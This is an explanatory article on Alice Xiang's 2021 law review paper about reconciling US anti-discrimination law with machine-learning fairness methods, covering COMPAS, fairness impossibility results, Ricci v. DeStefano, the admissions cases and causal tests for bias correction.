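# Alice Xiang's "Reconciling Legal and Technical Approaches to Algorithmic Bias"

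## Discrimination in US law and in machine learning before the article

*Reconciling Legal and Technical Approaches to Algorithmic Bias* is a 2021 article by Alice Xiang in the *Tennessee Law Review*. It is about statistical models that learn from past data and are used in decisions such as hiring, lending and pretrial release. These models can penalise some groups or work less well for them. Computer scientists have proposed many ways to correct this (bias mitigation), most of which need data on protected attributes, the traits such as race or sex that anti-discrimination law forbids as grounds for adverse decisions. US courts distrust decisions that use such data. Xiang worries that biased models could therefore pass as lawful while attempts to correct them count as discrimination. Her main claim is that causality, a concept judges and statisticians already share, can separate permitted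 uses of protected attributes from forbidden ones.

### What US law counts as discrimination

Disparate treatment means intentionally treating people differently because of a protected attribute. Employers seldom admit to a discriminatory motive, so courts also accept indirect proof. A rejected applicant might show that they were qualified and that the employer kept seeking applicants after turning them down. The employer must then give a legitimate reason for the rejection, and the applicant must show that the reason is a pretext.

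Disparate impact means unjustified unequal effects of a rule that is neutral on its face. Here the plaintiff need not prove intent. The Supreme Court recognised this kind of liability in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the federal statute on employment discrimination. A case has three steps:

1. The plaintiff shows that a practice produces unequal outcomes across groups.
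2. The defendant shows a business necessity for the practice. Xiang gives the example of a fire department that requires applicants to lift a certain weight. The rule may exclude more women than men, but it is lawful if the job demands such lifting.
3. The plaintiff can still win by proving that a less discriminatory alternative exists, which is another practice that serves the same business need with less disparate impact.

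A gap in outcomes is thus enough to open a case and never enough to decide one.

The discrimination law that applies depends on who makes the decision. The Equal Protection Clause of the Fourteenth Amendment applies to government but not to private firms. Private firms are subject to statutes such as Title VII and the Fair Housing Act, which each cover a particular field. Public employers must comply with both the Constitution and the statutes.

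Under the Equal Protection Clause, courts apply strict scrutiny when government classifies people by race. The government must show that the classification is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Classifications by sex face a milder test (intermediate scrutiny), and most others need only a rational basis. Strict scrutiny applies to racial classifications even when the government's intentions are good. In 1990 the Supreme Court allowed a milder test for federal programmes that used race for benign ends, but it overruled that decision in 1995 in *Adarand Constructors v. Peña*.

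These doctrines reflect a disagreement about what anti-discrimination law is for. Under the anti-classification principle, the law should forbid sorting people by protected attributes, whatever the purpose. Under the anti-subordination principle, it should dismantle hierarchies between groups, even if this requires attention to who belongs to which group. The Supreme Court leaned towards anti-subordination in *Lau v. Nichols* (1974), when it held that a school system discriminated against Chinese-speaking pupils by giving them the same English-language teaching as everyone else. It leaned strongly towards anti-classification in *Parents Involved* (2007), when it struck down two school districts' plans that used race in assigning pupils to schools. A developer who records race to correct a model has an anti-subordination purpose but may violate the anti-classification principle.

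### How machine learning researchers defined fairness

Computer scientists came to the subject largely through one dispute. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica investigated COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 for their risk of reoffending. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains that ProPublica's reporters obtained the 2013 and 2014 scores of people in Broward County, Florida, matched them with criminal records, and checked who was arrested again within two years. They treated any score above 4 as a prediction of higher risk. The results for the 6,150 Black and white defendants in the two-year comparison were as follows.

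| Measure | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate: share with a new arrest | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate: share rated higher risk among those with no new arrest | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate: share rated low risk among those with a new arrest | 28% | 48% |
| Positive predictive value: share with a new arrest among those rated higher risk | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica stressed the two middle rows. Among people who did not reoffend, Black defendants were about twice as likely as white defendants to be labeled higher risk. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS (now Equivant), pointed to the last row, where a higher-risk label meant about the same thing for both races. In *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp sided with the company, concluding that ProPublica had failed to show racial bias in COMPAS itself.

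The two camps were using different definitions of fairness. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, set the main candidates side by side:

- Calibration: people with the same score have the same chance of reoffending, whatever their group.
- Predictive parity: people above the high-risk cutoff have the same chance of reoffending, whatever their group.
- Error rate balance: the false positive rate and the false negative rate are each equal across groups.
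- Statistical parity: the same share of each group lands above the cutoff.

Group fairness requires some statistic to be equal across groups. Error rate balance and statistical parity are standard examples. COMPAS was nearly calibrated, and it satisfied predictive parity at cutoffs of 4 or more, but it failed error rate balance at every cutoff.

Chouldechova showed that this failure was unavoidable. Write p for a group's base rate, PPV for the positive predictive value, and FPR and FNR for the false positive and false negative rates. Then

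FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR).

The formula follows from the definitions of the rates. The reoffenders whom the tool correctly flags make up a share p × (1 − FNR) of the group. Multiplying by (1 − PPV) / PPV gives the share whom it flags wrongly, and dividing by 1 − p turns that into a rate among people who do not reoffend. If a tool has a predictive value of 60 percent and a false negative rate of 35 percent in both groups, the false positive rate is 45 percent in a group with a base rate of 51 percent and 28 percent in a group with a base rate of 39 percent. Closing that gap would make either the predictive values or the false negative rates unequal.

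Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a more general version for scores that serve as probabilities. They required scores to be calibrated within each group and balanced across groups, meaning that the average score for reoffenders is the same in both groups, as is the average score for non-reoffenders. These conditions can all hold only if the groups have equal base rates or the score predicts perfectly.

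Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate p. Let x be the average score of reoffenders and y that of non-reoffenders, and suppose each is the same in both groups. A group's average score is then px + (1 − p)y, and setting this equal to p gives p(1 − x) = (1 − p)y. Groups with different base rates can both satisfy this equation only if x is 1 and y is 0, which is perfect prediction. Similarly, a score can approximately meet all the conditions only if the base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect.

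The theorem implies that when base rates differ, any imperfect score is open to some reasonable complaint of bias, whether a model or a person produced it. It does not establish who was right about COMPAS, and Kleinberg and colleagues declined to recommend one definition over another. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) found that a processing error had inflated the overall recidivism rate in ProPublica's data to 45.1 percent, when the corrected rate is 36.2 percent. Correcting the error changes the base rates and predictive values in the table but barely changes the false positive and false negative rates, so ProPublica's central finding still holds.

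Researchers then proposed many new definitions of fairness, often testing them on the same Broward County data. This was awkward for lawyers, because a court that asked computer scientists how to measure bias would get several incompatible answers, many of them in terms that sounded like legal ones.

### Borrowed legal terms

*On the Legal Compatibility of Fairness Definitions* (2019), a short workshop paper by Xiang and Inioluwa Deborah Raji, gives examples of legal terms that took on different meanings in machine learning. Both were then at the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that works with companies and civil society groups on AI policy.

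"Disparate treatment" is the clearest example of a term that means different things in the two fields. In machine learning papers, it commonly means that a model takes a protected attribute as an input. In law, it depends on motive, which an algorithm doesn't have, and Xiang and Raji doubt that the concept applies to the non-human parts of a system at all. The confusion matters because researchers have cited the technical meaning as a reason to keep protected attributes out of corrective methods, whereas a court might care more about why the developer included them.

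"Disparate impact" similarly shrank to mean any difference in outcomes between groups. In a legal case, that is only the first of three steps, followed by business necessity and less discriminatory alternatives. (As printed, Xiang and Raji's sentence on the third step mistakenly makes the defendant liable when the plaintiff fails to find an alternative.) In the 2021 article, Xiang adds that technical papers often cite the "80 percent rule" of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency for job discrimination, as if it were the legal standard. The rule is a rough screen that flags a practice when one group's selection rate falls below four fifths of another's. It leaves out the second and third steps.

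Machine learning writers also tend to describe protected classes as minority or marginalised groups, but US law protects people of all races and both sexes alike, and white men brought many of the landmark cases. If courts accepted a fairness metric as evidence, members of the majority could use it too. Xiang and Raji ask researchers whether they would be happy with that. The term "affirmative action" is riskier still. One influential line of technical work used it to mean a guarantee of statistical parity, whereas the Supreme Court, as of 2019, prohibited racial quotas and point systems in university admissions and allowed race only as one factor in the review of individual applicants.

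Xiang and Raji give examples of these misreadings but do not count them, so their paper cannot show how common they were. Even if they were rare, they matter in practice, because a metric helps a plaintiff only if a judge will accept it as evidence, and a corrective method helps a company only if it is lawful.

People in law and policy also misunderstood machine learning. Lawmakers who favour blindness to protected attributes make bias hard to measure, since nobody can compare error rates across groups without knowing who belongs to which. Xiang and Raji also thought that judges and policymakers had little idea what would count as evidence of causation inside a model. They gave the example of a draft regulation from the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD).

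### HUD's rule for algorithms

HUD administers the Fair Housing Act, and its 2013 rule applied the three steps of an impact case to housing. In 2015 the Supreme Court confirmed in *Inclusive Communities* that plaintiffs may bring impact claims under the Act, but required a causal link between the defendant's policy and the disparity. HUD (2019) then proposed a new rule, which it said would bring its standard into line with that decision.

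The proposal included a defence for models such as risk assessment algorithms. The defendant would have to disclose the model's main inputs and show that none of them relied in any material part on substitutes or close proxies for protected attributes. A proxy is a variable correlated with a protected attribute, as zip codes often are with race. The defendant would also have to show that the model predicted credit risk or a similar valid objective. If the defence succeeded, the case would end at the first step, before the defendant had to prove business necessity or the plaintiff could propose a less discriminatory alternative.

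Xiang found the drafting weak. HUD did not say how close a "close" proxy had to be, and the requirement that a model be predictive is very easy to meet unless someone sets an accuracy threshold. The larger problem was the idea behind the defence. Machine learning researchers call it fairness through unawareness and regard it as naive, because many weak proxies together can stand in for the attribute that the developer removed. Xiang and Raji add that leaving race out of a model's inputs does not rule out a causal connection, which is what the Supreme Court had asked about.

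HUD dropped the defence and the specific language on algorithms from its September 2020 final rule, saying it was "premature at this time to more directly address algorithms". Xiang recalls in the Partnership on AI's *Crucial Yet Overlooked* that the organisation had filed one of the public comments against the defence. The final rule never took effect because a federal court in Massachusetts suspended it, and HUD (2021) proposed to restore the 2013 rule.

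Xiang still treats the episode as a warning, because the proposal would have been the first US regulation to define algorithmic discrimination and would have defined it by the presence or absence of protected attributes. The agency withdrew the provision within about a year, so it is weak evidence of where regulators were heading. The case law on race provides stronger support for her concern.

### Earlier scholarship and the article's origin

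Legal scholars had already identified parts of the conflict. In *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (2016), Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst described how models absorb past discrimination from their data and how hard it is to reconcile the doctrines of disparate treatment and disparate impact, but they did not settle which corrective methods a developer may lawfully use. Joshua Kroll and colleagues, in *Accountable Algorithms* (2017), drew on a Supreme Court decision about a discarded promotion test for firefighters to suggest that developers might not be allowed to correct a model after the fact. That left open what someone who discovers bias late should do. Jason Bent, in *Is Algorithmic Affirmative Action Legal?* (2020), examined race-conscious correction mainly through Title VII and, on Xiang's account, left the constitutional limits on government largely open. Xiang set out to cover constitutional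 and statutory rules together and to offer a test that could work under both.

Xiang began the article at the Partnership on AI, where she headed research on fairness, transparency and accountability. She introduced it in a post for the organization, *To Prevent Algorithmic Bias, Legal and Technical Definitions around Algorithmic Fairness Must Align*, as the sequel to her paper with Raji. That paper had described the mismatch, and the new one would look for solutions. The article was a finalist for the best paper award at We Robot 2020, a conference on law and policy for robotics. By the time the *Tennessee Law Review* published it, Xiang had moved to Sony AI as a senior research scientist and lead for AI ethics.

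## The article's diagnosis: correcting bias uses data that the law distrusts

In a post for the Partnership on AI, Xiang compared bias mitigation to putting a thumb on the scale for a disadvantaged group. She argues that removing protected attributes and their close proxies from the data (fairness through unawareness) does little to reduce bias and can make it worse, though it might seem safer given the courts' distrust of mitigation. Lenders already work under a similar rule. Federal regulations forbid them to consider protected attributes in any aspect of a credit transaction.

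### Why removing protected attributes fails

Removal fails partly because weak proxies add up. Suppose there are two groups of equal size and a set of yes-or-no variables, each true of 60 percent of one group and 40 percent of the other. Guessing someone's group from one variable is right 60 percent of the time. If the variables are independent within each group, going with the majority of 25 variables is right about 85 percent of the time, and with 101 variables, about 98 percent. Real variables overlap, so accuracy rises more slowly, but models can use a great many of them. Xiang mentions a child welfare tool whose developers could draw on more than 800 variables per person. If past decisions were correlated with race, a model trained on them will use whatever combination of variables best reproduces them, even if nobody tells it to look for race.

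Leaving out a variable also distorts the effect a model assigns to the others, which statisticians call omitted-variable bias. Xiang's example is a model that predicts mortality to help doctors or insurers choose between treatment and hospice care. Suppose women in the data die at a lower rate than men and weigh less on average. A model without data on sex will overestimate how much body weight raises the risk of death, because weight partly stands in for being male.

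A linear model that omits sex gives weight a coefficient of b + cd, where b is the true effect of one kilogram on the risk of death, c is the extra risk of being male at a given weight, and d is the rise in the probability that a patient is male with each added kilogram. If b is 0.1 percentage points, c is 4 points and d is 0.02 (again invented numbers), the coefficient is 0.18 points, almost twice the true effect. The model overstates the risk for heavy women and understates it for light men. The mistake is hard to spot because weight probably has some effect on mortality.

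Some methods, called "disparate learning processes", use protected attributes while a model is learning but withhold them when it makes decisions. Harned and Wallach (2020), in *Stretching Human Laws*, call a strategy built on these methods a "Goldilocks" solution for employment because it reduces bias and, in their view, still complies with Title VII. Xiang is less enthusiastic because such a model still has to rely on proxies, and imperfect proxies can hurt the people the correction is meant to help. If zip code stands in for race, the correction will improve results for minority applicants in mostly minority neighbourhoods but may worsen them for minority applicants who live elsewhere.

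Removing a variable such as race from a model also offers little protection against a developer who wants to discriminate. Models can perform equally well while appearing to rely on different variables. Statisticians call this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one crime. If the law banned a biased model for using race, its developer could build another that reached the same decisions without visibly using race, and an inspector who checked only the list of inputs would approve it.

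### When a protected attribute adds context

Protected attributes can also help a model to interpret other information. In Xiang's hypothetical example, a car insurer finds that people with red cars have more accidents, because flashy cars attract reckless drivers. But red is a lucky colour in some Asian cultures, so Asian drivers may choose it for reasons unrelated to recklessness.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80 percent of red-car drivers are non-Asian and have an accident risk of 10 percent, while 20 percent are Asian and have a risk of 5 percent. A model without data on race estimates the risk for every red-car driver at 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 5 = 9 percent. An insurer using this estimate charges Asian drivers for 4 percentage points more risk than they carry and non-Asian drivers for 1 point less. Because there are four times as many non-Asian drivers, the errors cancel out and the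 insurer sees nothing wrong in its totals. If the developer adds a variable for Asian drivers of red cars (an interaction term), the insurer can charge each group for its own risk.

In this example, the more accurate model also helps the minority. But if the two risks were swapped, the same interaction term would raise premiums for Asian drivers. Accuracy and fairness to a disadvantaged group can still go together in practice. Xiang cites a 2018 study by Jon Kleinberg and others, in which including race in a model of college admissions improved the predicted grades of admitted students and could also raise the share who were Black. Jennifer Skeem and Christopher Lowenkamp (2020) found that using race could improve both the accuracy and the racial equity of recidivism predictions.

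The Wisconsin Supreme Court has accepted the argument that considering sex makes risk scores more accurate. Eric Loomis pleaded guilty to attempting to flee a traffic officer and to driving a car without its owner's consent. The judge ruled out probation, partly because COMPAS rated Loomis a high risk. Loomis argued that the judge had violated due process by considering a score that took sex into account. Because the details of COMPAS were proprietary, the two sides could not agree on how it used sex. Loomis thought that it treated being male as a risk factor, while the state said that it compared each offender with others of the same sex.

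The Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled against Loomis in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016) without settling that dispute. It reasoned that a tool that ignored sex would misclassify both men and women, and that using sex to improve accuracy did not serve a discriminatory purpose. It also found that Loomis had not proved that the judge relied on sex in sentencing him.

Xiang notes that Loomis brought no equal protection claim, which is an important limit on the ruling. Such a claim would have raised *Craig v. Boren* (1976), in which the US Supreme Court struck down an Oklahoma law that let women buy weak beer at 18 and men only at 21. As in *Loomis*, the state had statistics supporting its position. A model that used race would face strict scrutiny, on which *Loomis* gives no guidance.

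### Government: the admissions cases

A strict anti-classification rule would rule out most published methods of bias mitigation. Xiang reads *Adarand*, the 1995 decision that extended strict scrutiny to well-meant federal programmes, as leaving some room for them. The majority accepted that benign and malicious uses of race differ, but worried that courts could not easily tell them apart, and described strict scrutiny as the way to do so.

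Xiang looks at university admissions to see how courts had handled the use of race in practice. Admissions was one of the few areas where the Supreme Court had allowed public bodies to weigh race. This part of the article describes the law before 2023, when the Court ruled against race-conscious admissions.

In *Bakke* (1978) the Court struck down a medical school's policy of reserving 16 places for minority applicants, but it accepted diversity as a compelling interest. Universities then had to describe their diversity goals clearly enough for a judge to review them, without naming a target number. In *Fisher v. University of Texas* (2016) the Court said such a goal should not be "reduced to pure numbers". A developer cannot comply with that, because an algorithm can only pursue a goal expressed in numbers.

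Two U.S. Supreme Court decisions about the University of Michigan, issued on the same day in 2003, illustrate the difficulty. The undergraduate college scored applicants on a 150-point scale, and 100 points secured admission. Grades and test scores could earn up to 110 points, according to Gillman, Graber and Whittington's edited version of *Gratz v. Bollinger*. Black, Hispanic and Native American applicants received an extra 20 points (PBS, 2003). In *Gratz v. Bollinger* (2003), the Court struck down the policy because it gave every such applicant a fifth of the points needed for admission "solely because of race".

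The law school, which received more than 3,500 applications a year for about 350 places, considered race as one factor among many in each file and did not assign points. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld that policy by five votes to four in *Grutter v. Bollinger* (2003). Only Justices O'Connor and Breyer were on the winning side in both cases.

Xiang sees no meaningful mathematical difference between the two policies. If race can help an applicant at all, it adds something to the chance of admission, and the undergraduate college made the amount explicit. Justice Souter made the same point in his *Gratz* dissent. The college's scale also gave 20 points for athletic ability or socioeconomic disadvantage and 10 for living in Michigan, and the Court did not object to those.

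Xiang's claim is slightly too strong mathematically. A fixed bonus is the same for everyone, whereas a person reading whole files can give race more weight in one than in another, much as the interaction term let race change the meaning of a red car. Xiang does consider more flexible formulas, such as a separate model for each race or a multiplier in place of a bonus, but doubts that they would satisfy a court that wants each applicant judged as an individual. Ho and Xiang (2020), in *Affirmative Algorithms*, read the admissions cases as barring formal, quantitative weights for race regardless of purpose. If they are right, a subtler formula would not help, because courts would object to any formula that gives race a weight.

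Xiang suggests that the two policies differ mainly in how visible race is, an idea from the legal scholar Richard Primus. When a school reserves 16 places for minority applicants, everyone can see that they are competing with one another. An admissions officer who knows that the school would like about 16 minority students may choose the same people, but outsiders see a single competition among all applicants.

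The history of admissions in Texas fits this reading. After a federal appeals court barred the University of Texas law school from considering race in 1996, the state guaranteed places at its public universities to pupils in the top tenth of their high school class. Because many Texas schools are segregated in practice, the plan raised minority enrolment without mentioning race. It filled more than three quarters of the places in the year Abigail Fisher applied, and it hurt her chances more than any direct use of race did. Fisher sued over the direct use of race instead, and proposed expanding the plan. In the 2016 decision the Court said that the plan's basic purpose was to increase minority enrolment, but nobody had asked it to rule on the plan. One plaintiff's choice of target is weak evidence about the law, but it suggests which uses of race provoke lawsuits.

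If courts applied the same instinct to algorithms, developers could use race only by hiding it. That would be easy, because companies treat their models as trade secrets, outsiders need expertise to examine them, and a large set of weak proxies can replace an explicit race variable. Xiang considers this incentive dangerous at a time when many people are calling for audits of algorithms used in criminal justice, employment and healthcare. For similar reasons, Xiang rejects a compromise called anti-balkanisation, under which courts would judge race-conscious measures by their effect on social cohesion. Openly measuring and correcting racial bias draws attention to race, so a court concerned with cohesion might prefer that developers keep quiet about it.

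### Private firms: a biased hiring model

Xiang argues that a private employer's biased model could survive claims of both disparate treatment and disparate impact. She draws on the case of a résumé filter that Amazon revealed in 2018 it had abandoned. The model had learned from past applications, in which women had succeeded less often. It marked down graduates of women's colleges and counted "women's chess club" against applicants, even though it counted "chess club" in their favor.

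Xiang imagines a less blatant filter that uses the employer's own records to predict an applicant's first-year performance review from their years of relevant experience and college major. Suppose it rejects a woman with an economics degree because employees with computer science degrees received better reviews. Most computer science graduates are men, so the filter may undervalue women generally.

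If the applicant claims disparate treatment, the employer can cite the low score as a legitimate reason. The applicant must then show that this reason is a pretext, but no manager has said anything incriminating, and a college major is plausibly relevant to the job. If the claim is disparate impact, the employer can answer that the filter predicts good work, which is an obvious business need.

That leaves the applicant to propose a less discriminatory alternative. The employer has tuned the model to be as accurate as possible on its own data, so a correction will usually make it look less accurate, even when the data are biased. Xiang concludes that the applicant would need either less biased data or a fundamentally better technique, and calls both "a tall order".

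A plaintiff could still challenge the employer's defence. If managers gave women unfairly low reviews, the filter predicts the managers' opinions rather than the quality of the work, so the plaintiff could dispute the claim of business necessity. The plaintiff could also argue that the employer could have used a less discriminatory model, since researchers have disputed how hard such models are to find. But both arguments require access to the model and its data, which rejected applicants rarely have.

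### *Ricci v. DeStefano* and late correction

An employer who notices the bias and wants to correct it runs a different risk. In 2003, 118 firefighters in New Haven, Connecticut, took exams for promotion to lieutenant or captain. The Supreme Court's opinion, which FindLaw reproduces, gives these results:

| Group | Passed lieutenant exam | Pass rate | Passed captain exam | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
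| White | 25 of 43 | 58.1% | 16 of 25 | 64% |
| Black | 6 of 19 | 31.6% | 3 of 8 | 37.5% |
| Hispanic | 3 of 15 | 20% | 3 of 8 | 37.5% |

The city's rules made only the top scorers eligible for the vacant posts: ten white candidates for lieutenant, and seven white and two Hispanic candidates for captain. The city threw out the results because it feared a disparate impact suit from minority firefighters. White and Hispanic firefighters who had done well then sued for disparate treatment.

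The firefighters won. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the city had acted because of race, whatever its motive. An employer may act because of race to avoid disparate impact liability only if it has a "strong basis in evidence" that it would otherwise be liable. The justices chose this test as a middle course. The firefighters had argued that the employer must at least be actually violating the law, while the city had argued that a good-faith fear of liability should be enough.

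New Haven failed the legal test even though the exam pass rates fell well short of the 80 percent rule. Besides the statistical gap, the city needed strong evidence that the exams were unrelated to the job or that it was passing over an equally valid alternative with less disparate impact, and the Court found no such evidence of either.

Kroll and colleagues based their warning about correcting a model after training on this decision. Xiang thinks they overlook what influenced the Court, starting with the firefighters' effort. Frank Ricci, who is dyslexic, told the city's civil service board that he had studied 8 to 13 hours a day and had spent more than $1,000 on study materials and on paying a neighbour to record them. Few people prepare for an algorithm in this way, and many do not know that a company is using their data. Developers also routinely change models after release, so a correction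 seldom upsets anyone's expectations. The argument would be weaker for an employer who withdrew job offers after correcting the model used to make them.

The Court also did not object to New Haven considering race before the exams. The city's consultant deliberately included extra minority firefighters in its study of the jobs, and two thirds of the examiners were from minorities. The opinion expressly allows employers to consider beforehand how to make a test fair to people of every race. Primus's idea of visibility would explain the difference, since throwing out the results created identifiable victims and the earlier choices did not. A developer who corrects a model before anyone uses it is in a position fairly similar to the consultant's. But Xiang is reluctant to rely on visibility because it would again reward developers for secrecy.

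Primus also suggests that the Court distrusted the city as an institution. City politicians may favour one group to win its votes, and judges are more comfortable with race-conscious remedies that a court has ordered. Private companies develop most algorithms, so on this view their corrections should attract less suspicion. This is legally the weakest of Xiang's replies, because Title VII also covers private employers and the Court worded its test to cover any employer.

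Xiang's discussion of the case also omits a passage that should worry developers. Title VII forbids employers to adjust employment test results on the basis of race, and the Court reasoned that if New Haven could not rescore the exams, it could hardly discard them. If a court treated a hiring model's output as a test score, a correction that raised or lowered scores by race would look much like the adjustment the statute forbids.

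Xiang concludes that *Ricci* does not ban correction after training, but that nobody can predict how the Court would treat it. Justice Scalia wrote in a concurrence that a "war between disparate impact and equal protection" was coming, and Xiang thinks a case about an algorithm might start it. When the article appeared, no court had ruled on algorithmic bias mitigation. In *Race-Aware Algorithms* (2022), Pauline Kim objects to the assumption that the law forbids any consideration of race. But many companies were already avoiding collecting demographic data because they feared liability.

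The "strong basis in evidence" test would be especially hard for the employer in Xiang's hiring example to meet. If a court treats the correction as disparate treatment, the employer must have strong evidence that the uncorrected filter is unlawful. By Xiang's analysis, the filter would probably survive a disparate impact claim, so the employer would lack that evidence. The employer could therefore be liable for correcting a filter that undervalues women, even though keeping the filter could be lawful.

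## The article's proposal: causal tests and responsibility for past discrimination

Xiang proposes to resolve this dilemma for employers by having judges examine how using a protected attribute affects a model's decisions, instead of checking whether the attribute appears in the model or its training data. A developer can use data on sex to penalise women, or to remove a penalty that past managers imposed on them. Xiang argues that removing such a penalty is neutral towards sex, even though it requires data on sex.

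### How a causal test works

Causal inference is the part of statistics that deals with what would have happened under different conditions. The basic obstacle is missing data. Someone who takes an aspirin and loses a headache cannot find out whether it would have gone away anyway. To apply the idea to discrimination, an analyst has to:

1. specify an intervention, meaning what changes and at what moment;
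2. estimate the outcome under that change (the counterfactual);
3. compare the estimate with what actually happened;
4. state the assumptions behind the estimate, so that a court can examine them.

The choice of intervention determines which bias the analyst measures. When a firm rejects a woman, Xiang prefers to ask whether it would have hired her if it had perceived her as male. This isolates the firm's own bias because the rest of her life stays the same. If the question were instead whether the firm would have hired her had she been born male, the answer would mix the firm's bias with the other effects of how society treats people because of their sex, since she might have studied something else, had different jobs or skipped college. Some would say that this second question has no answer, because the man in it is a different person.

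Shifting from traits to perceptions, as James Greiner and Donald Rubin proposed, makes experiments possible. Nobody can randomly assign race, but Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan could send employers fictitious résumés under white-sounding or African-American-sounding names and compare the responses.

Developers usually have only records of past decisions, so they depend more on assumptions. Rahmattalabi and Xiang (2022), in *Promises and Challenges of Causality for Ethical Machine Learning*, a follow-up to the article, list four:

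- One candidate's perceived trait does not affect another's outcome. This fails if a recruiter who has just passed three outstanding women feels obliged to favour the next man.
- Each label stands for a single treatment. This fails if the data record only "male" and "female" but the employer treats non-binary applicants differently.
- The groups overlap. If every woman in the pool has a PhD and every man a master's degree, no analysis can separate sex from education.
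- No hidden factor influences both the perceived trait and the outcome. Nobody can verify this from records alone.

### Three different causal questions

Xiang presents causality as common ground because US statutes forbid decisions made "because of" a protected attribute. But the article combines three questions that can have different answers.

- Did the trait cause the decision? This is the disparate treatment question, and the perceived-sex test addresses it directly. Even here the fit is imperfect, because a plaintiff under Title VII need only show that the trait was a motivating factor, whereas the federal age discrimination statute requires that the decision would have been different without it.
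- Did the policy cause the disparity? This is the disparate impact question.
- Does the correction cancel an earlier effect? This is what a developer needs to know when changing a model.

In *Inclusive Communities* (2015), a disparate impact case, a Dallas non-profit alleged that a Texas agency had put too much subsidised housing in mostly Black areas and too little in white suburbs. The Supreme Court set a "robust causality requirement", partly because it feared that defendants would otherwise adopt numerical quotas to avoid liability. It said that the causal link might be missing if, for instance, federal law left the agency little discretion.

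Xiang at one point describes the required connection as one between the decision-making process and the protected attribute, which is not quite what the Court required. A fire department's lifting test can cause a disparity between men and women even if perceived sex has no effect on the result, because it would reject a weak applicant whatever sex the examiner believed them to be. The Court also told courts to prefer race-neutral remedies, as Xiang concedes in a footnote, so the decision offers little support for race-conscious correction.

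Whether a policy caused a disparity also depends on what would have replaced it. Binkyte, Grozdanovski and Zhioua (2022), in *The Causal Case Against Algorithmic Discrimination*, propose comparing a trait's total effect on an algorithm's predictions with its effect on past human decisions. A model that perfectly copied a firm's biased managers would show no difference on this measure. The firm could say that the disparity would exist without the model, even though the model's decisions would still be biased.

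### The promotion example

Xiang illustrates a correction with a company that wants an algorithm to help choose whom to promote. The company discovers that its managers promoted women less often than men with similar reviews, qualifications and experience. It could model how the managers treated men, apply that model to the women's records, and train the algorithm on the result.

Xiang gives no figures. The ones below are invented, and they use reviews as the only qualification.

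| | Promoted with strong reviews | Promoted with weak reviews | Promoted overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 60 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 80 of 200 (40%) |
| Women, as recorded | 15 of 50 | 15 of 150 | 30 of 200 (15%) |
| Women, at the men's rates | 30 of 50 | 30 of 150 | 60 of 200 (30%) |

The correction removes 15 points of the original 25-percentage-point gap, which came from treating people with the same reviews differently. It leaves the 10 points that come from women's weaker reviews. A developer who wanted statistical parity would have raised the women's rate to 40 percent. This is why Xiang thinks a causal correction can avoid the charge of racial or sexual balancing.

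The result is accurate only if the reviews are fair. Suppose fair managers would have given strong reviews to 100 of the women, the same number as for the men. At the men's promotion rates, the company would then promote 40 percent of women, so it would be responsible for the whole gap. But the correction in the table would treat the 10 points caused by biased reviews as legitimate.

Rahmattalabi and Xiang demonstrate this problem in simulated hiring data, where an analysis that began after the interview gave nearly the same answer no matter how much bias they had built into the interview scores. They propose starting the analysis earlier and estimating the intermediate results first. For the company, that would mean first estimating what reviews the women would have received as men, then whether they would have been promoted.

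The starting point can greatly change the estimate. Using records of police stops, Rahmattalabi and Xiang estimated that being perceived as Black rather than white raised the chance of arrest by 8.2 percentage points if the analysis began with the decision to search, and by 3.9 points if it began with the decision to arrest.

The example also assumes that the managers treated men correctly. Applying the women's rates to men would also remove the unequal treatment, by cutting men's promotions to 20 percent. Promotions are usually limited, too. If the company still had only the original 110 places, the corrected ratio of 80 men to 60 women would give men about 63 of them, 17 fewer than before. The men who lost promotions might see themselves much as the successful candidates in *Ricci* did.

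### Whose discrimination a correction may address

A causal estimate can also help show who caused a disparity, which matters because the Supreme Court limits what past discrimination can justify a racial remedy. In *Bakke*, Justice Powell rejected the medical school's aim of countering discrimination in society at large because the school had not identified any discrimination of its own. In *Wygant v. Jackson Board of Education* (1986), the Court ruled against a school board that had used race in deciding which teachers to lay off. Societal discrimination alone was "too amorphous a basis" for such a remedy. Neither school district in *Parents Involved* could rely on past segregation, because Seattle's schools had never been segregated by law and a court had already found that Jefferson County, Kentucky, had dealt with the effects of its own segregation.

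These cases are a serious obstacle, because a biased model has usually learned from other people's discrimination. Xiang points out that responsibility can be hard to divide. For example, a county with a history of biased policing may have contributed a small part of the national data behind the risk tool it now uses. Xiang argues that the county should answer for the tool's future decisions even if it is not responsible for the history in the data. This is a sensible policy argument, but to accept it, courts would have to go further than they did in *Bakke* or *Wygant*.

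Xiang also distinguishes measurement error, where the data are inaccurate, from population disparities, which are real differences between groups, often the result of systemic inequality. Arrest records contain measurement error if police patrol some neighbourhoods more heavily than others. In Xiang's illustration, people with five arrests in a heavily policed area might have committed three crimes on average, while someone with five arrests elsewhere is more likely to have committed five. Correcting for this error would make the tool better at predicting crime, and Xiang expects few objections.

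A population disparity is harder to deal with. If historical exclusion left a group poorer, and poverty led to more theft, lowering the group's risk scores would mean discounting thefts that happened. Xiang does not say whether a developer should do this.

The distinction between measurement error and real differences does not determine who is responsible for either. A county may be using arrest data that another county's police distorted, while a city may have created a real difference in wealth through its own housing policies. Under *Wygant*, the city could have the stronger case for a racial remedy, even though correcting measurement error is less controversial.

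Xiang suggests that, in the policing case, a jurisdiction estimate what its arrest rates would have been without disproportionate policing. A judge would then decide whether correcting for that policing is a compelling interest and whether the estimate is reasonable. The estimate would depend heavily on assumptions about crimes the police never recorded.

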